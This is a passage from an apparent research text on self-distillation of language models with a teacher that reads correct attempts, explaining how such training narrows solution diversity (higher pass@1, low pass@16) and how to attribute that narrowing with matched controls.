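where $u(y)$ is the amount by which reading a correct attempt raises the log-probability of $y$. If a model factors an equation twice as often as it expands it, most of the attempts that the teacher reads will factor. Suppose this raises the log-probability of factoring by 1 more than that of expanding, and $\beta=0$. The ratio then grows from 2 to about 5.4, although both methods are correct.

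The science questions were multiple choice, so a model that varies its guesses gets a higher pass@16 without knowing more. A second experiment is less open to this objection. Models had to find a path through a network to one of two targets, and some routes in training were shorter than others. When the test networks had broken links on the routes to one target, the self-distilled model solved almost none of them, however many attempts it made, because it had learned only the easy routes. Giving the teacher more varied demonstrations from other models did not help.

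Such narrowing can also have causes other than privileged information. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports that ordinary distillation from a separate teacher also raised pass@1 while pass@16 stayed far below the teacher's. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), self-distillation with reverse KL made the student's outputs collapse towards a few answers, and using other divergences or updating the teacher more slowly counteracted this. To attribute a low pass@16 to privileged information, an auditor therefore needs a matched control trained without that information but with the same divergence and teacher update schedule.
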